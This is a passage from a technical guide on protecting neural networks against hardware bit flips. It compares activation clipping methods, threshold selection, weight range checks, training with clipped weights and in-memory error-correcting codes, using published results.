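Replacing NaN explicitly before the clamp fixes this, as does using the "keep if inside the bounds" form throughout. The same model can behave differently on another framework or chip, so the checks should be tested in the final, compiled version by feeding a NaN and an infinity into each one on the device that will run the network and inspecting the output.

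## Choosing the clipping thresholds

Saturation and zeroing both need a bound. A bound that is too high leaves moderately wrong values in the network, while one that is too low also changes correct values. Engineers can use the largest value seen in profiling, lower the bound to some percentile of the profiled values, search for a better bound by injecting faults, or train the bounds as if they were weights. The later options take more work, which is worthwhile mainly when faults are frequent or the number format makes them hard to detect.

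In an INT8 network that runs entirely on integers, the quantization software has already set the clipping thresholds at the limits of the calibrated range, so only a tighter threshold could catch more corrupted values.

### The profiled maximum

Ranger sets each threshold to the largest value that the activation function produced during profiling. This needs no labels, retraining or assumptions about faults. Chen and colleagues ran 186,056 ImageNet training images through VGG16, the largest network they tested, in about an hour. The maximum in each of the 13 layers levelled off quickly as the amount of data increased.

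A short calculation predicts how often correct values will exceed bounds set this way. Suppose the profiling images and a new image come from the same source. Among these *n* + 1 images, each is equally likely to produce the largest activation in a given layer, so the new image exceeds the profiled maximum with a probability of at most 1/(*n* + 1). With *L* checked layers, the expected share of inputs that cause a false alarm is at most

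*L* / (*n* + 1)

For VGG16, this limit is 13/186,057, or about 3.5 images in 50,000. Chen and colleagues observed 5, which is consistent with it. With 1,000 profiling images, the limit would be 1.3% of inputs.

If the check saturates, clipping an occasional fault-free value may be acceptable. Chen and colleagues found no loss of fault-free accuracy in any of their eight networks. SqueezeNet, a compact image classifier, even gained 0.004 percentage points, or two images in 50,000. They attribute the gain to the bound trimming a large value that had contributed to a wrong label. Ahmadilivani (2025), in *Assessment and Enhancement of Hardware Reliability for Deep Neural Networks*, profiled with only 3,000 images and tested three networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The largest of the six losses was 0.15 points, and the others were 0.01 or less. Zeroing makes each false alarm more harmful, so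 it needs more profiling data or some margin above the profiled maximum.

The maximum also depends on the single most extreme value in the profiling data, so one unusual image, or one fault during profiling, can raise the bound for the whole layer. A bound that is too high causes no false alarms or loss of accuracy in fault-free runs, so only a test with injected faults will reveal it.

### A lower percentile

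Ignoring the most extreme values tightens a bound. Chen and colleagues tried this on a version of the Dave steering model that they had retrained to output degrees. Their 99.9% bound covers 99.9% of the activations recorded in profiling.

The tighter bound protected the model better. The share of faults that moved the steering angle by more than 120 degrees fell from 2.23% with the maximum to 0.27% with the 99.9% bound. But accuracy without faults got worse:

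| Bound | Root mean square error (RMSE) | Average deviation per frame |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (maximum) | 6.07 | 2.65 |
| 99.9% | 8.57 | 2.88 |
| 99% | 12.37 | 4.08 |
| 98% | 13.94 | 4.88 |

Chen and colleagues call the loss at 99.9% marginal, which fairly describes the 9% rise in average deviation but not the 41% rise in RMSE. RMSE squares each error before averaging, so a few large errors raise it sharply. This suggests that most frames hardly changed and a few became much worse, which is not a marginal loss in a car. For example, the same increases could occur if about one frame in 700 went wrong by nearly 160 degrees while the others stayed the same.

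A 99.9% bound covers 99.9% of individual activations, not 99.9% of inputs. In a layer with 100,000 activations, it clips about 100 of them on an average input.

It is also misleading to compare the two effects directly, because the SDC rate counts only runs with a fault, while the loss of accuracy affects every run. Suppose that a fault affects a fraction *q* of runs, that the tighter bound lowers the SDC rate by *B*, and that it spoils a fraction *A* of outputs that would otherwise have been right. It prevents more bad outputs than it causes only if

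*qB* > *A*

For Dave, *B* is 0.0196. If *A* is one in 700, the 99.9% bound gives a net benefit only when faults affect more than about 7% of runs. That value of *A* is a rough estimate, but soft errors in computed values are so rare that even a much smaller loss would outweigh the benefit. A tight bound is easier to justify for stored weights, where faults persist from run to run.

Low bounds are particularly risky in regression models, which output a quantity instead of a label. Ma and Bloom (2026), in *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals*, argue that these models depend on both the size and the pattern of their internal values, so clipping designed for classifiers can be harmful, useless or too rigid. The Dave results are consistent with that argument.

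### Searching with injected faults

FT-ClipAct measures how well each candidate threshold works instead of guessing the best bound from a percentile. Hoang and colleagues inject faults into the weights at a range of fault rates, plot accuracy against fault rate, and score each threshold by the area under the curve. Thresholds that work across the whole range therefore score higher than those that work at only one fault rate.

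This score forms a bell-shaped curve when plotted against the threshold. It is low at very low thresholds, because the layer loses most of its normal activations, and at very high ones, because faulty values get through. The best threshold lies in between, often below the profiled maximum. Because the curve has one peak, an interval search can find the best threshold without testing every value.

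This example uses a layer with a profiled maximum of 30 in a network with ten output labels. Each round divides the current interval into three equal parts and scores the four end points. The peak must lie between the two neighbours of the best-scoring point, so those neighbours become the ends of the next interval. The scores below are invented, and a score of 1 means perfect accuracy at every fault rate.

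| Round | Thresholds tested | Scores | Best threshold | Next interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 10, 20, 30 | 0.10, 0.55, 0.62, 0.50 | 20 | 10 to 30 |
| 2 | 10, 16.7, 23.3, 30 | 0.55, 0.66, 0.58, 0.50 | 16.7 | 10 to 23.3 |

A threshold of 0 sets every activation in the layer to 0, so the network does no better than picking one of its ten labels at random. After two rounds, the best threshold found is 16.7, a little over half the profiled maximum. A full search repeats this process for every layer.

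With tuned thresholds, AlexNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 51.16% to 69.36% at a fault rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. For VGG-16, the abstract of Hoang and colleagues' paper gives an average improvement of 68.92% at a fault rate of 10⁻⁵, but the introduction and results section give different figures, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

The search is slow. Searching a seven-layer network with five rounds per layer, two new thresholds per round, six fault rates and 50 random fault patterns at each rate would take 21,000 passes through the test images, so people are tempted to use few images. When Ahmadilivani ran the search on 1,000 images, fault-free accuracy fell by between 0.90 and 4.69 points, the largest loss of any method in the comparison. A sample that small gives only a rough estimate of accuracy, because an accuracy of 90% measured on 1,000 images has a standard error of about one point.

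The score may also be part of the cause. Fault-free accuracy is only one end of the curve, so a threshold can score well by improving accuracy at high fault rates even if it reduces accuracy in normal use. Users of this method should limit the loss of fault-free accuracy and reject any threshold that exceeds the limit. The range of fault rates also needs justification, because a range far above the hardware's actual fault rates favours thresholds that are too low.

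### Learning the bounds

A single bound for a whole layer must be at least as high as the largest normal value of any neuron in it. *FitAct* (Ghavami, Sadati and colleagues, 2021) found that the largest normal output varied widely from neuron to neuron in the second layer of VGG16. If the layer's bound is 30, a bit flip can raise a neuron that normally stays below 1 to 29 without exceeding the bound. FitAct therefore gives every neuron its own bound, λ, and learns these bounds after the network's ordinary training.

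Training adjusts a number by measuring how a small change in it affects the error. Zeroing makes this difficult because the output jumps at the bound, so FitAct replaces the jump with a smooth drop. With a positive constant *k* that sets how steep the drop is, the function is

*f*(*x*) = max(0, *x* / (1 + e^(*k*(*x* − λ))))

For λ = 10 and *k* = 5, an input of 9 gives 8.94, an input of 10 gives 5, and an input of 11 gives 0.07.

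The formula printed in the paper, max(0, *x* − *x*/(1 + e^(*k*(*x* − λ)))), behaves as described only if *k* is negative. With positive *k*, it removes normal values and keeps huge ones. The same is true of the printed formula for ProAct, a later method. The smooth function also turns an infinite input into NaN because it divides infinity by infinity. Once training is over, replacing it with a plain check that zeroes NaN and any value outside the learned bounds avoids this problem.

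Each bound starts at the largest value that its neuron produced on the training set. The weights stay fixed, and training changes only the bounds, to minimize

ordinary loss + (ζ/*N*) × Σ λᵢ²

where *N* is the number of neurons and ζ is a constant. The second term pushes the bounds down, and the first pushes back when accuracy suffers. The designer also sets a limit on how much fault-free accuracy the model may lose. No faults are involved at this stage. FitAct assumes that the lowest bounds that preserve accuracy also protect best, which is plausible but needs a fault test afterwards.

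Ghavami and colleagues tested AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with fault rates from 10⁻⁷ to 3 × 10⁻⁵. They flipped bits in the weights, biases and stored bounds. On CIFAR-10 at a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, ResNet50 kept 84.81% accuracy with FitAct and 52.47% with FT-ClipAct, while VGG16 kept 90.28% with FitAct and 61.63% with FT-ClipAct. Ranger gave almost no protection at that rate. Learning FitAct's bounds took between 1 and 21 minutes, about 6% of the original training time.

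### Training one layer at a time

Ahmadilivani noticed that FitAct's bounds were higher than necessary. After FitAct had set AlexNet's bounds, training those of each layer separately lowered them further and made the network more resistant to faults. ProAct builds on this finding. It uses one bound per layer, except in the last layer before the output. Every neuron there has its own bound because the activations of faulty and fault-free networks look similar in early layers and differ most in the last ones. ProAct also stores far fewer bounds than FitAct.

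ProAct works in four steps:

1. Profile the network and set each bound to the largest value seen.
2. Replace every ReLU with the smooth bounded function, and keep an unbounded copy of the network as a "teacher".
3. Train the bounds of the last layer for 50 passes through the training data, with all weights fixed.
4. Move back one layer at a time to the first, training each layer's bound for 20 passes.

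The training loss is

*L* = *D*(bounded network, teacher) + cross-entropy + γ*R*(λ)

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the bounded network's output probabilities differ from the teacher's. Cross-entropy is the usual classification loss, *R* penalizes large bounds, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The teacher's probabilities carry more information than the correct label alone. For example, if the teacher gives an image a 70% chance of being a cat and a 25% chance of being a dog, the bounds should preserve both probabilities.

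Ahmadilivani compared the three methods using 500 fault injections at each rate. The accuracy drops below include any loss that the bounds caused even without faults.

| Network and dataset | Bit error rate | FT-ClipAct | FitAct | ProAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 10⁻⁶ | 7.67 | 4.34 | 2.52 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.19 | 2.61 | 1.88 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 10⁻⁶ | 9.09 | 1.53 | 1.42 |
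| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.89 | 6.31 | 5.28 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 10⁻⁷ | 6.74 | 6.34 | 4.40 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 12.75 | 11.24 | 9.37 |

ProAct performs best in every comparison, but the table includes only fault rates at which ProAct stayed within 5 points of its normal accuracy on CIFAR-10 and within 10 points on CIFAR-100. All the methods lost much more accuracy at higher rates.

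The VGG-16 figures on CIFAR-10 conflict with those of Ghavami and colleagues. At the same fault rate and in the same number format, accuracy with FT-ClipAct fell by 3 points in one study and 32 in the other, while the results for FitAct roughly agree. The likely reason is the choice of threshold. Ghavami and colleagues describe FT-ClipAct's bound as the largest activation observed in the layer, but FT-ClipAct starts its search from that value, so they may have tested the method without tuning it. If so, much of FitAct's apparent advantage came from comparing tuned bounds with untuned ones. Compared with a tuned FT-ClipAct, giving each neuron its own bound improved accuracy by only about half a point in VGG-16. The improvement was 7.6 points in ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, but more than half of that arose because FT-ClipAct's thresholds had lowered accuracy even without faults.

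Both studies used 32-bit fixed-point numbers with 15 bits for the whole-number part, so no value could exceed about 32,768. In FP32 and BF16, the most harmful flips produce values so large that they exceed even a loose bound. If the check then zeroes these values, learned bounds should help less. With saturation, learned bounds would still help, because the bound is also the replacement value.

### Retraining the whole network

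FitAct and ProAct fit the bounds to a fixed network. The opposite approach sets the bounds first and retrains the weights around them. Esposito, Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Application-Level Hardening Techniques for Neural Networks on GPUs*, compared two such methods with Ranger. Adaptive Clipper replaces ReLU with a bounded function and repeats the original training. The other is the reordered network with ReLU6 from Cavagnero and colleagues, which has a fixed bound of 6. These were the fault-free accuracies:

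| Network | Unprotected | Ranger | Adaptive Clipper | Fixed bound of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 98.00% | 98.00% | 98.00% | 97.00% |
| MnasNet | 83.00% | 83.00% | 83.00% | 70.3% |
| MobileNet V2 | 78.99% | 78.99% | 74.46% | 84.36% |
| ResNet-18 | 85.72% | 85.72% | 82.59% | 77.00% |
| SqueezeNet | 77.50% | 77.50% | 82.50% | 76.25% |

The fixed bound failed on MnasNet, a classifier designed for phones, even after retraining. Esposito and colleagues attribute this to the network's more widely spread activations. MobileNet V2 already had the bound because it used ReLU6. Retraining raised or lowered accuracy by up to 5 points, so it is hard to tell how much of each change came from the bound.

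Retraining did not clearly outperform profiling in the fault tests. In LeNet-5, the share of single bit flips in weights that had critical effects fell from 3.31% to 0.85% with Adaptive Clipper, 0.97% with Ranger and 1.84% with the fixed bound. In MnasNet, Ranger reduced the share by 1.17 percentage points and Adaptive Clipper by 0.5. For a model that already works, profiling seems the better first choice.

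### What each method needs

| Method | Labels | Data | Assumed fault rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profiled maximum | No | Representative inputs | No |
| Lower percentile | Only to measure the loss of accuracy | Representative inputs | Only to judge whether the loss is worthwhile |
| FT-ClipAct search | Yes | Labelled sample, used thousands of times | Yes |
| FitAct | Yes | Training set | No |
| ProAct | Yes | Training set and an unbounded copy of the model | No |
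| Adaptive Clipper | Yes | Training set and the original training settings | No |

Individual bounds also need more profiling data. By the argument used for VGG16, 100,000 neurons with bounds taken from 3,000 images could produce about 33 false alarms on every new input. Many of these values would exceed their bounds only slightly, and Ahmadilivani found that using profiled maxima for each neuron reduced accuracy by at most 0.19 points. The loss could be larger with zeroing.

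### How a bad threshold shows

The clearest sign that a threshold is too low is a drop in fault-free accuracy, but an average can hide it. Dave's average deviation barely changed at the 99.9% bound, while its worst errors apparently grew a great deal. In a classifier, a low bound may affect one rare class and leave overall accuracy almost unchanged. Comparing the model's outputs with and without the checks on each input, and examining the largest differences, can reveal these errors.

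Another sign is a check that fires on clean inputs, which is more sensitive than accuracy and needs no labels. If far more than *L*/(*n* + 1) of the held-out inputs set off a check placed at the profiled maximum, those inputs probably differ from the profiling data.

Thresholds are hardest to choose for a model that receives a new kind of input after release. A camera system profiled on daytime footage might produce much larger activations when headlights shine into the lens at night. The bounds would then clip correct values, possibly in the unusual situations where those values matter most. Chen and colleagues, Ghavami and colleagues, and Ahmadilivani all tested on images from the same datasets they used to set the bounds, so their fault-free results don't cover this case. Language models have a related problem with rare but important large activations.

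Engineers can usually tell such inputs from faults if the system records each alarm. Saving some reference inputs that triggered no checks during validation also helps.

| Cause of the alarm | Same input run again | Reference inputs | Typical value in FP32 or BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault in a computed value | Alarm disappears | No alarm | Often enormous |
| Corrupted weight | Alarm returns | Often an alarm | Usually enormous |
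| New kind of input | Alarm returns | No alarm | Usually just above the bound |

Setting the bound above the profiled maximum reduces false alarms in which a correct value exceeds that maximum. In FP32 and BF16, if out-of-range values are set to zero, even doubling the bound should miss few harmful faults. A margin misses more of them in FP16 and fixed point, where faulty values are smaller. It also does more harm with saturation, because doubling the bound doubles the value that replaces a faulty one.

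### A procedure for choosing and checking a threshold

1. **Set the limits first.** Decide how much fault-free accuracy the model may lose, which errors are unacceptable and which faults the hardware is likely to produce.
2. **Collect separate datasets.** Use one for profiling, one for tuning and one for the final test. Include rare conditions such as night scenes or unusual sensors in all of them, and keep a further set of inputs unlike anything in the profiling data.
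3. **Profile the final version of the model.** Use the number format and software that will run in service. Record the maximum of each layer for every input, so that a single odd input is easy to find. Rerun any input that sets a new maximum, in case a fault caused it.
4. **Check that there is enough data.** Plot the maximum of each layer against the number of inputs, and use *L*/(*n* + 1) to estimate the false alarm rate. Add data if the curve is still rising or the estimate is too high.
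5. **Start with the profiled maximum.** With zeroing in FP32 or BF16, add a generous margin. With saturation, keep any margin small.
6. **Test without faults.** On the tuning data, count the alarms in each layer and compare accuracy with and without the checks, both overall and for each class. For a regression model, look at the RMSE and the largest errors as well as the average.
7. **Test with faults.** Inject the faults from step 1 into weights, computed values or both. If the SDC rate is low enough, keep the bounds.
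8. **Tighten only if necessary.** Look for the layers that let harmful faults through and lower their bounds first, by percentile or by search. If that costs too much accuracy, learn the bounds with ProAct or FitAct. Repeat steps 6 and 7 after every change.
9. **Run the final test once.** Use the data set aside for it, then try the unfamiliar inputs. If they set off many checks, widen the bounds or change the replacement rule from zeroing to saturation.
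10. **Keep watching after release.** Log the layer and value of every alarm, and run the reference inputs regularly. Profile again after any retraining, fine-tuning or quantization, and after any change to the way the system prepares its inputs.

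## Bounding stored weights

Bounds are easier to set for weights than for activations because weights don't change with the input. After training, software can read the smallest and largest weights from the model file without profiling data. Restricting weights to this range never alters a correct one.

A range check suits floating-point weights. In INT8, almost every flip leaves the weight in range, so the check catches few of them. Limiting weights during training can instead reduce the effect of each flip. It can also keep most weights so small that one stored bit in each becomes redundant and can hold part of an error-correcting code. A more recent scheme, designed for GPU memory, corrects only the rough size of a damaged value and leaves smaller errors uncorrected.

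### Checking weights on use

Abumandour (2024), in *Resilient Neural Networks at the Edge*, proposes the simplest version. The software stores the smallest and largest parameter values in the whole model. During inference, it checks each parameter against this range and sets the top exponent bit to 0 in any parameter that falls outside it.

Clearing the top exponent bit usually restores the exact original value, which saturation and zeroing cannot do. If 0.5 has become 1.7 × 10³⁸, clearing the bit gives 0.5 again. The method also works for values from 1 up to 2. Flipping that bit turns 1.5 into NaN but leaves the mantissa unchanged, so clearing it restores 1.5, as long as the check counts NaN as out of range. A weight of 2 or more that leaves the range ends up close to 0 instead, because its top exponent bit should have been 1. A MobileNetV1 model that detects people in images had only 13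 weights of 2 or more among its 221,794 parameters.

The rule fails to correct some flips when the range is narrow. Suppose all weights lie within ±0.5 and a flip in a lower exponent bit turns 0.005 into 1.28. The check detects that 1.28 is out of range, but the top exponent bit is already 0, so clearing it changes nothing. A second step would fix this by setting any value still out of range to zero.

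Abumandour tested six networks, most small enough for phones and sensors. The tests followed Hong and colleagues' method, with a sample of 100,000 parameters for the larger networks. The table gives the share of parameters in which a single bit flip can lower accuracy by at least 50% or 10%.

| Network | 50% loss, no check | 50% loss, with check | 10% loss, no check | 10% loss, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
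| AutoEncoder (machine noise) | 30.61% | 0.33% | 64.99% | 0.59% |
| DS-CNN (spoken keywords) | 50.57% | 2.30% | 51.95% | 7.94% |
| MobileNetV1 | 0.24% | 0.0% | 9.60% | 0.44% |
| ResNet-8 | 48.12% | 0.53% | 48.74% | 2.81% |
| ResNet-50 | 13.00% | 0.11% | 31.00% | 0.11% |
| DenseNet121 | 21.09% | 0.04% | 32.40% | 0.09% |

DS-CNN benefits least. Abumandour attributes its remaining vulnerability to its small size (fewer than 25,000 parameters), which makes it sensitive even to moderate changes in a weight.

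A single range for the whole model is also weak because it has to be as wide as the widest layer's. For example, a weight of exactly 0 becomes 2 when its top exponent bit flips, and 2 passes the check if any parameter in the model is that large. Abumandour therefore also tried a separate range for each tensor (an array of weights or other parameters). In DS-CNN this lowered the vulnerable share from 2.30% to 1.5% at the 50% threshold and from 7.94% to 6.4% at the 10% threshold. It made little difference to the less vulnerable networks, and it adds more stored bounds that an attacker could tamper with. Even per-layer ranges would miss the flips in *TFL* (2026), an attack on language models that flips only bits that leave each weight between its layer's minimum and maximum.

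### Training with clipped weights

Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2021), in *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness*, limit the weights during training instead. Their first aim was to save energy by running accelerator chips at a lower voltage, which causes memory errors at rates far above those of soft errors. At a bit error rate of 1%, about 8% of 8-bit weights contain a flipped bit, and 13.5% of 64-bit words contain two or more, which is more than ordinary ECC can correct.

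At every training step, weight clipping saturates the weights at a limit chosen by the designer, such as ±0.1. It is tempting to think that this helps simply because a smaller range means smaller errors. In INT8, flipping the first bit changes a weight by 128 times the scale factor. Halving every weight in a layer also halves the scale factor, and the numbers change as follows:

| | Range ±0.5 | Range ±0.25 |
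|---|---|---|
| Scale factor | 0.0039 | 0.0020 |
| Weight stored as +3 | 0.0118 | 0.0059 |
| Error from flipping its first bit | 0.504 | 0.252 |
| Error divided by weight | 42.7 | 42.7 |

Halving the range of the weights does not by itself protect the network from bit flips. The absolute error from a flip halves, but so does the weight, so the relative error stays the same. A classifier usually gives the same answer when all its weights shrink by the same factor, because its scores shrink together.

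Stutz and colleagues attribute the benefit to how clipping interacts with the training loss. Minimizing cross-entropy pushes the network toward confident predictions, which require one score far above the others. If no weight can be large, the network can produce such a score only by using many weights at once.

For example, suppose ten inputs all equal 1 and the score should also be 1. The network could use one weight of 1 and nine of 0, or ten weights of 0.1. Flipping the first bit of any of the ten weights shifts the score by about 1 in the first case, where the range is ±1, but by only about 0.1 in the second, where the range is ±0.1.

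They tested this explanation with label smoothing, which trains a network to aim for 90% confidence in the correct label rather than 100%. If clipping works because training pushes the network toward high confidence, label smoothing should weaken the protection. At a bit error rate of 1%, label smoothing raised the test error of a clipped network from 13.08% to 29.40%, close to the 32.05% of a network without clipping. This is fairly strong evidence for the explanation.

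The details of quantization also affected robustness to bit flips. An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal this, because all the variants below had a fault-free test error of 4.3% to 4.7% on CIFAR-10.

| 8-bit quantization | Test error at 0.05% flipped bits | Test error at 0.5% flipped bits |
|---|---|---|
| One range for the whole network | 86.01% | 90.71% |
| A symmetric range for each layer | 5.51% | 24.76% |
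| A range for each layer that need not be symmetric | 6.47% | 40.78% |
| The same, stored as unsigned integers | 6.97% | 17.00% |
| The same, rounding to the nearest code | 5.10% | 11.28% |

With signed integers, an asymmetric range makes the network less robust to bit flips because the first bit no longer matches the sign of the weight. Unsigned integers avoid that problem. Stutz and colleagues call the scheme in the last row robust quantization, and it is easy to adopt.

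On top of clipping and robust quantization, they trained the network with flipped bits:

1. Clip the weights to their limit and quantize them.
2. Run a batch of training images through the network and compute how each weight should change.
3. Flip random bits in the quantized weights at a chosen rate, run the same batch again and compute the changes a second time.
4. Apply both sets of changes to a floating-point copy of the weights that never contains flips.

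The flips used in training have to be new each time. A network trained on one fixed pattern of flips at a rate of 2.5% had a test error of 7.87% on that pattern. When the rate was lowered to 1%, its error rose to 14.14%, even though training had included every one of those flips. Training on random flips generalized much better. Networks trained this way, with a separate clipping limit for each layer, kept their test error below 8% on error patterns measured from two memory chips.

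These are the test errors on CIFAR-10 for an 8-bit network with 5.5 million weights:

| Training | No flips | 0.5% | 1% | 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust quantization only | 4.32% | 11.28% | 32.05% | 68.65% |
| With one clipping limit of 0.1 | 4.82% | 6.95% | 8.93% | 12.22% |
| With a limit for each layer, at most 0.25 | 4.96% | 6.21% | 7.04% | 8.14% |
| With a limit for each layer and random flips at 1% | 4.62% | 5.62% | 6.36% | 7.02% |

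Clipping alone brings most of the gain in robustness and lowers fault-free accuracy by about half a percentage point. A limit of 0.025 was too tight, because the network could no longer reach high confidence and its fault-free error rose to 7.10%.

For deliberate attacks, Stutz and colleagues replaced the random flips in step 3 with the most damaging ones that a gradient-based search could find. The attacker in their tests knows all the weights and can flip at most one bit in each. With 320 flips, the worst test error was 91.18% for robust quantization alone, which is no better than guessing among ten labels. Clipping reduced the error to 60.76%, clipping combined with random flips in training reduced it to 33.86%, and training on the attack itself reduced it to 26.22%. With 640 flips, the error was between 77% and 84% for all three defences. On TinyImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 labels,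 240 flips pushed the error above 96% for every method. Clipping therefore forces an attacker to flip more bits, which helps when flips are hard to produce, but it does not stop an attacker who can flip several hundred.

Clipping the weights also does little to protect against faults outside the stored weights. When Stutz and colleagues flipped 0.5% of the activation bits, tightening the per-layer weight limit from 0.25 to 0.1 raised the test error from 21.58% to 27.36%.

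### Using the spare bit for an error-correcting code

Clipping makes flips less harmful but does not correct them. *In-Place Zero-Space Memory Protection for CNN* (Guan, Ning and colleagues, 2019) uses a limit on INT8 weights to correct flips exactly, including those that leave a weight within range. Standard ECC needs 8 extra bits for every 64 bits of data, but this method stores the check bits inside the weights.

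In a study of nine image classifiers, at least 99.7% of the weights had integer codes smaller than 64 in magnitude. In 8-bit two's complement, every integer from −64 to 63 begins with two equal bits (+3 is 00000011 and −5 is 11111011), so the second bit can be recovered by copying the first. Eight weights fill a 64-bit block, and if seven of them are in this range, the block has seven spare bits. Seven bits are exactly enough for a code that protects the other 57, correcting any single flip and detecting any two.

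The method works as follows:

1. During training, keep the first seven weights of every block between −64 and 63. The eighth can take any value.
2. Before deployment, compute the seven check bits and write one into the second bit of each of the first seven weights.
3. Whenever the chip reads a block, its ECC hardware gathers the check bits and corrects a single flip anywhere in the block.
4. The hardware then copies the first bit of each of the seven small weights over its second bit.

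Suppose a weight is +3 and its check bit is 1. Memory then holds 01000011, which would be read as 67 without decoding. If a fault flips the first bit, memory holds 11000011. The decoder flips that bit back and then copies it over the second bit, which gives 00000011, or +3. Without the code, the same flip would have turned +3 into −125.

Step 1 takes some care because large weights occur about equally often in all eight positions. After every training batch, Guan and colleagues clip the weights in the first seven positions to the range −64 to 63. After the first batch, clipping lowered SqueezeNet's accuracy from 31.38% to 11.54%. With further training, accuracy rose to 57.11% after about four passes through the training data, slightly above the 57.01% of the ordinary INT8 version.

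The table shows how many percentage points of ImageNet accuracy each network lost to random bit flips. The parity method adds one bit to each weight to detect flips and sets a weight to zero when it detects one.

| Network and bit error rate | Unprotected | Parity and zeroing | Standard ECC | In-place code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, 10⁻⁴ | 1.35 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| VGG16, 10⁻³ | 21.93 | 1.04 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
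| ResNet-18, 10⁻⁴ | 4.35 | 0.59 | −0.03 | −0.08 |
| ResNet-18, 10⁻³ | 72.96 | 4.35 | 2.80 | 2.96 |
| SqueezeNet, 10⁻⁴ | 9.39 | 0.66 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| SqueezeNet, 10⁻³ | 64.83 | 8.16 | 5.37 | 5.19 |

The in-place code matches standard ECC because both correct one flip per 64 bits of weights. Both fall short at a flip rate of 10⁻³ because some blocks then contain two or more flips, about 2,800 of 1.5 million blocks in ResNet-18. Zeroing a weight that fails its parity check works surprisingly well, and Guan and colleagues found that replacing the weight with the average of its neighbours did worse.

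More recent codes are designed to tolerate much higher error rates. *SANAI* (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) first finds the layers in which flips do the most damage. It computes check bits for the highest bits of those layers' weights and hides them in the lowest bits of weights in less sensitive layers. A secret key determines which weights share a block. The method needs no retraining. Accuracy stayed within about one point of normal at bit error rates up to 12%, in image classifiers and in language models with up to 13 billion parameters.

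That figure is generous because Rahaman and colleagues flip bits only in the protected layers and leave the layers that carry the check bits free of errors. The stronger of their two codes protects 48 bits with 88 check bits and can correct 12 flips. At a flip rate of 12%, about 6 of the 48 protected bits flip, well below that limit. If the check bits flipped at the same rate, a block would contain about 16 flips on average, and most blocks would have too many to correct.

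In-place codes also perform poorly when one physical fault damages many neighbouring bits. Ko and colleagues simulated faults that scramble a 16-bit stretch of memory. Value-Aware Parity Insertion, an in-place code that corrects two flips per 64-bit block, repaired only 0.2% of them.

### Protecting the range instead of the bits

Ko and colleagues' RangeGuard handles such bursts by using the memory's check bits to recover a corrupted value's approximate size instead of its exact bits. GPU memory typically provides 16 check bits for each 256-bit block. Restoring one completely scrambled 32-bit value would take at least 64 check bits, but restoring a 4-bit label that records its approximate size takes only 8.

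In this example, memory holds a block of eight FP32 weights, and the memory controller holds a range map, a table that divides all possible values into 16 labelled ranges. The map is invented, but like the simpler of the maps Ko and colleagues describe, it uses only the exponent. The limits double from one label to the next, so label 12 covers magnitudes from 0.5 up to 1 and label 13 covers those from 1 up to 2. Label 0 covers everything below about 0.00024, and label 15 covers everything from 4 upwards.

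When the chip writes the block, the controller computes the eight labels. It then uses a Reed–Solomon code, which corrects whole symbols rather than single bits, to compute four 4-bit check symbols (16 bits in total) from the labels. The controller stores the check symbols with the original weights and discards the labels.

When the chip reads the block, the controller recomputes the labels from the values read from memory. The decoder compares them with the check symbols and can correct any two wrong labels. The controller then replaces each weight whose label was corrected with a representative value from the correct range, here the lowest. In the table, faults have hit three of the eight weights.

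| Written | Label | Read from memory | Label on reading | Passed to the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 12 | 2.0 × 10³⁸ | 15 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 6 | 0.01 | 6 | 0.01 |
| 0.02 | 7 | 0.02 | 7 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.069 | 9 | 0.069 |
| 0.3 | 11 | 0.3 | 11 | 0.3 |
| 0.005 | 5 | 1.28 | 13 | 0.0039 |
| 0.04 | 8 | 0.04 | 8 | 0.04 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 0.2 | 10 | 0.2 |

The mantissa flip that changed 0.1 to 0.069 goes uncorrected and uses none of the code's capacity, because the value kept its label. An ordinary bound could easily miss the change from 0.005 to 1.28, since many models contain weights as large as 1.28, but RangeGuard detects it by comparing each weight with its own former range. The result would have been the same if all 64 bits of the two corrected weights had been scrambled. With three wrong labels, the decoder would normally report an uncorrectable error. A map based on the exponent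 alone cannot detect a flipped sign.

Ko and colleagues ran their accuracy tests in BF16, where a block holds 16 values and each label has to be shorter. One layout uses 4-bit labels and can repair one 32-bit stretch per block, while the other uses 2-bit labels and can repair two. Two bits allow only four coarse ranges. In an example map from Ko and colleagues, one range covers every magnitude below 2 and is represented by 0.5. If the top exponent bit of a 0.01 weight flipped, the weight would be restored as 0.5, which is 50 times too large but far less harmful than the unrepaired value of 3.4 × 10³⁶.

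They injected a realistic mixture of faults into stored weights and activations, and did 100 runs at each fault rate. Most of the faults were bursts affecting up to 32 neighbouring bits.

| Model | Accuracy drops sharply without protection at | Accuracy stays near normal with RangeGuard up to |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁶ |

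Llama-3.2-1B lost only a little accuracy even at 10⁻⁵. The layout with 4-bit labels worked better for this model and ResNet-50, while Llama-3.1-8B did better with 2-bit labels and the ability to repair two stretches.

In the simulations, conventional memory protection detected more than 99.99% of the 32-bit bursts but could correct almost none of them, so the program would have to stop or reload its data. RangeGuard instead keeps the program running with approximate values. These are acceptable for neural network weights but not for program code or financial records, so the controller would apply RangeGuard only to chosen regions of memory. The method needs a new memory controller, which Ko and colleagues have designed and simulated but not built into a GPU.

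### What quantization leaves exposed

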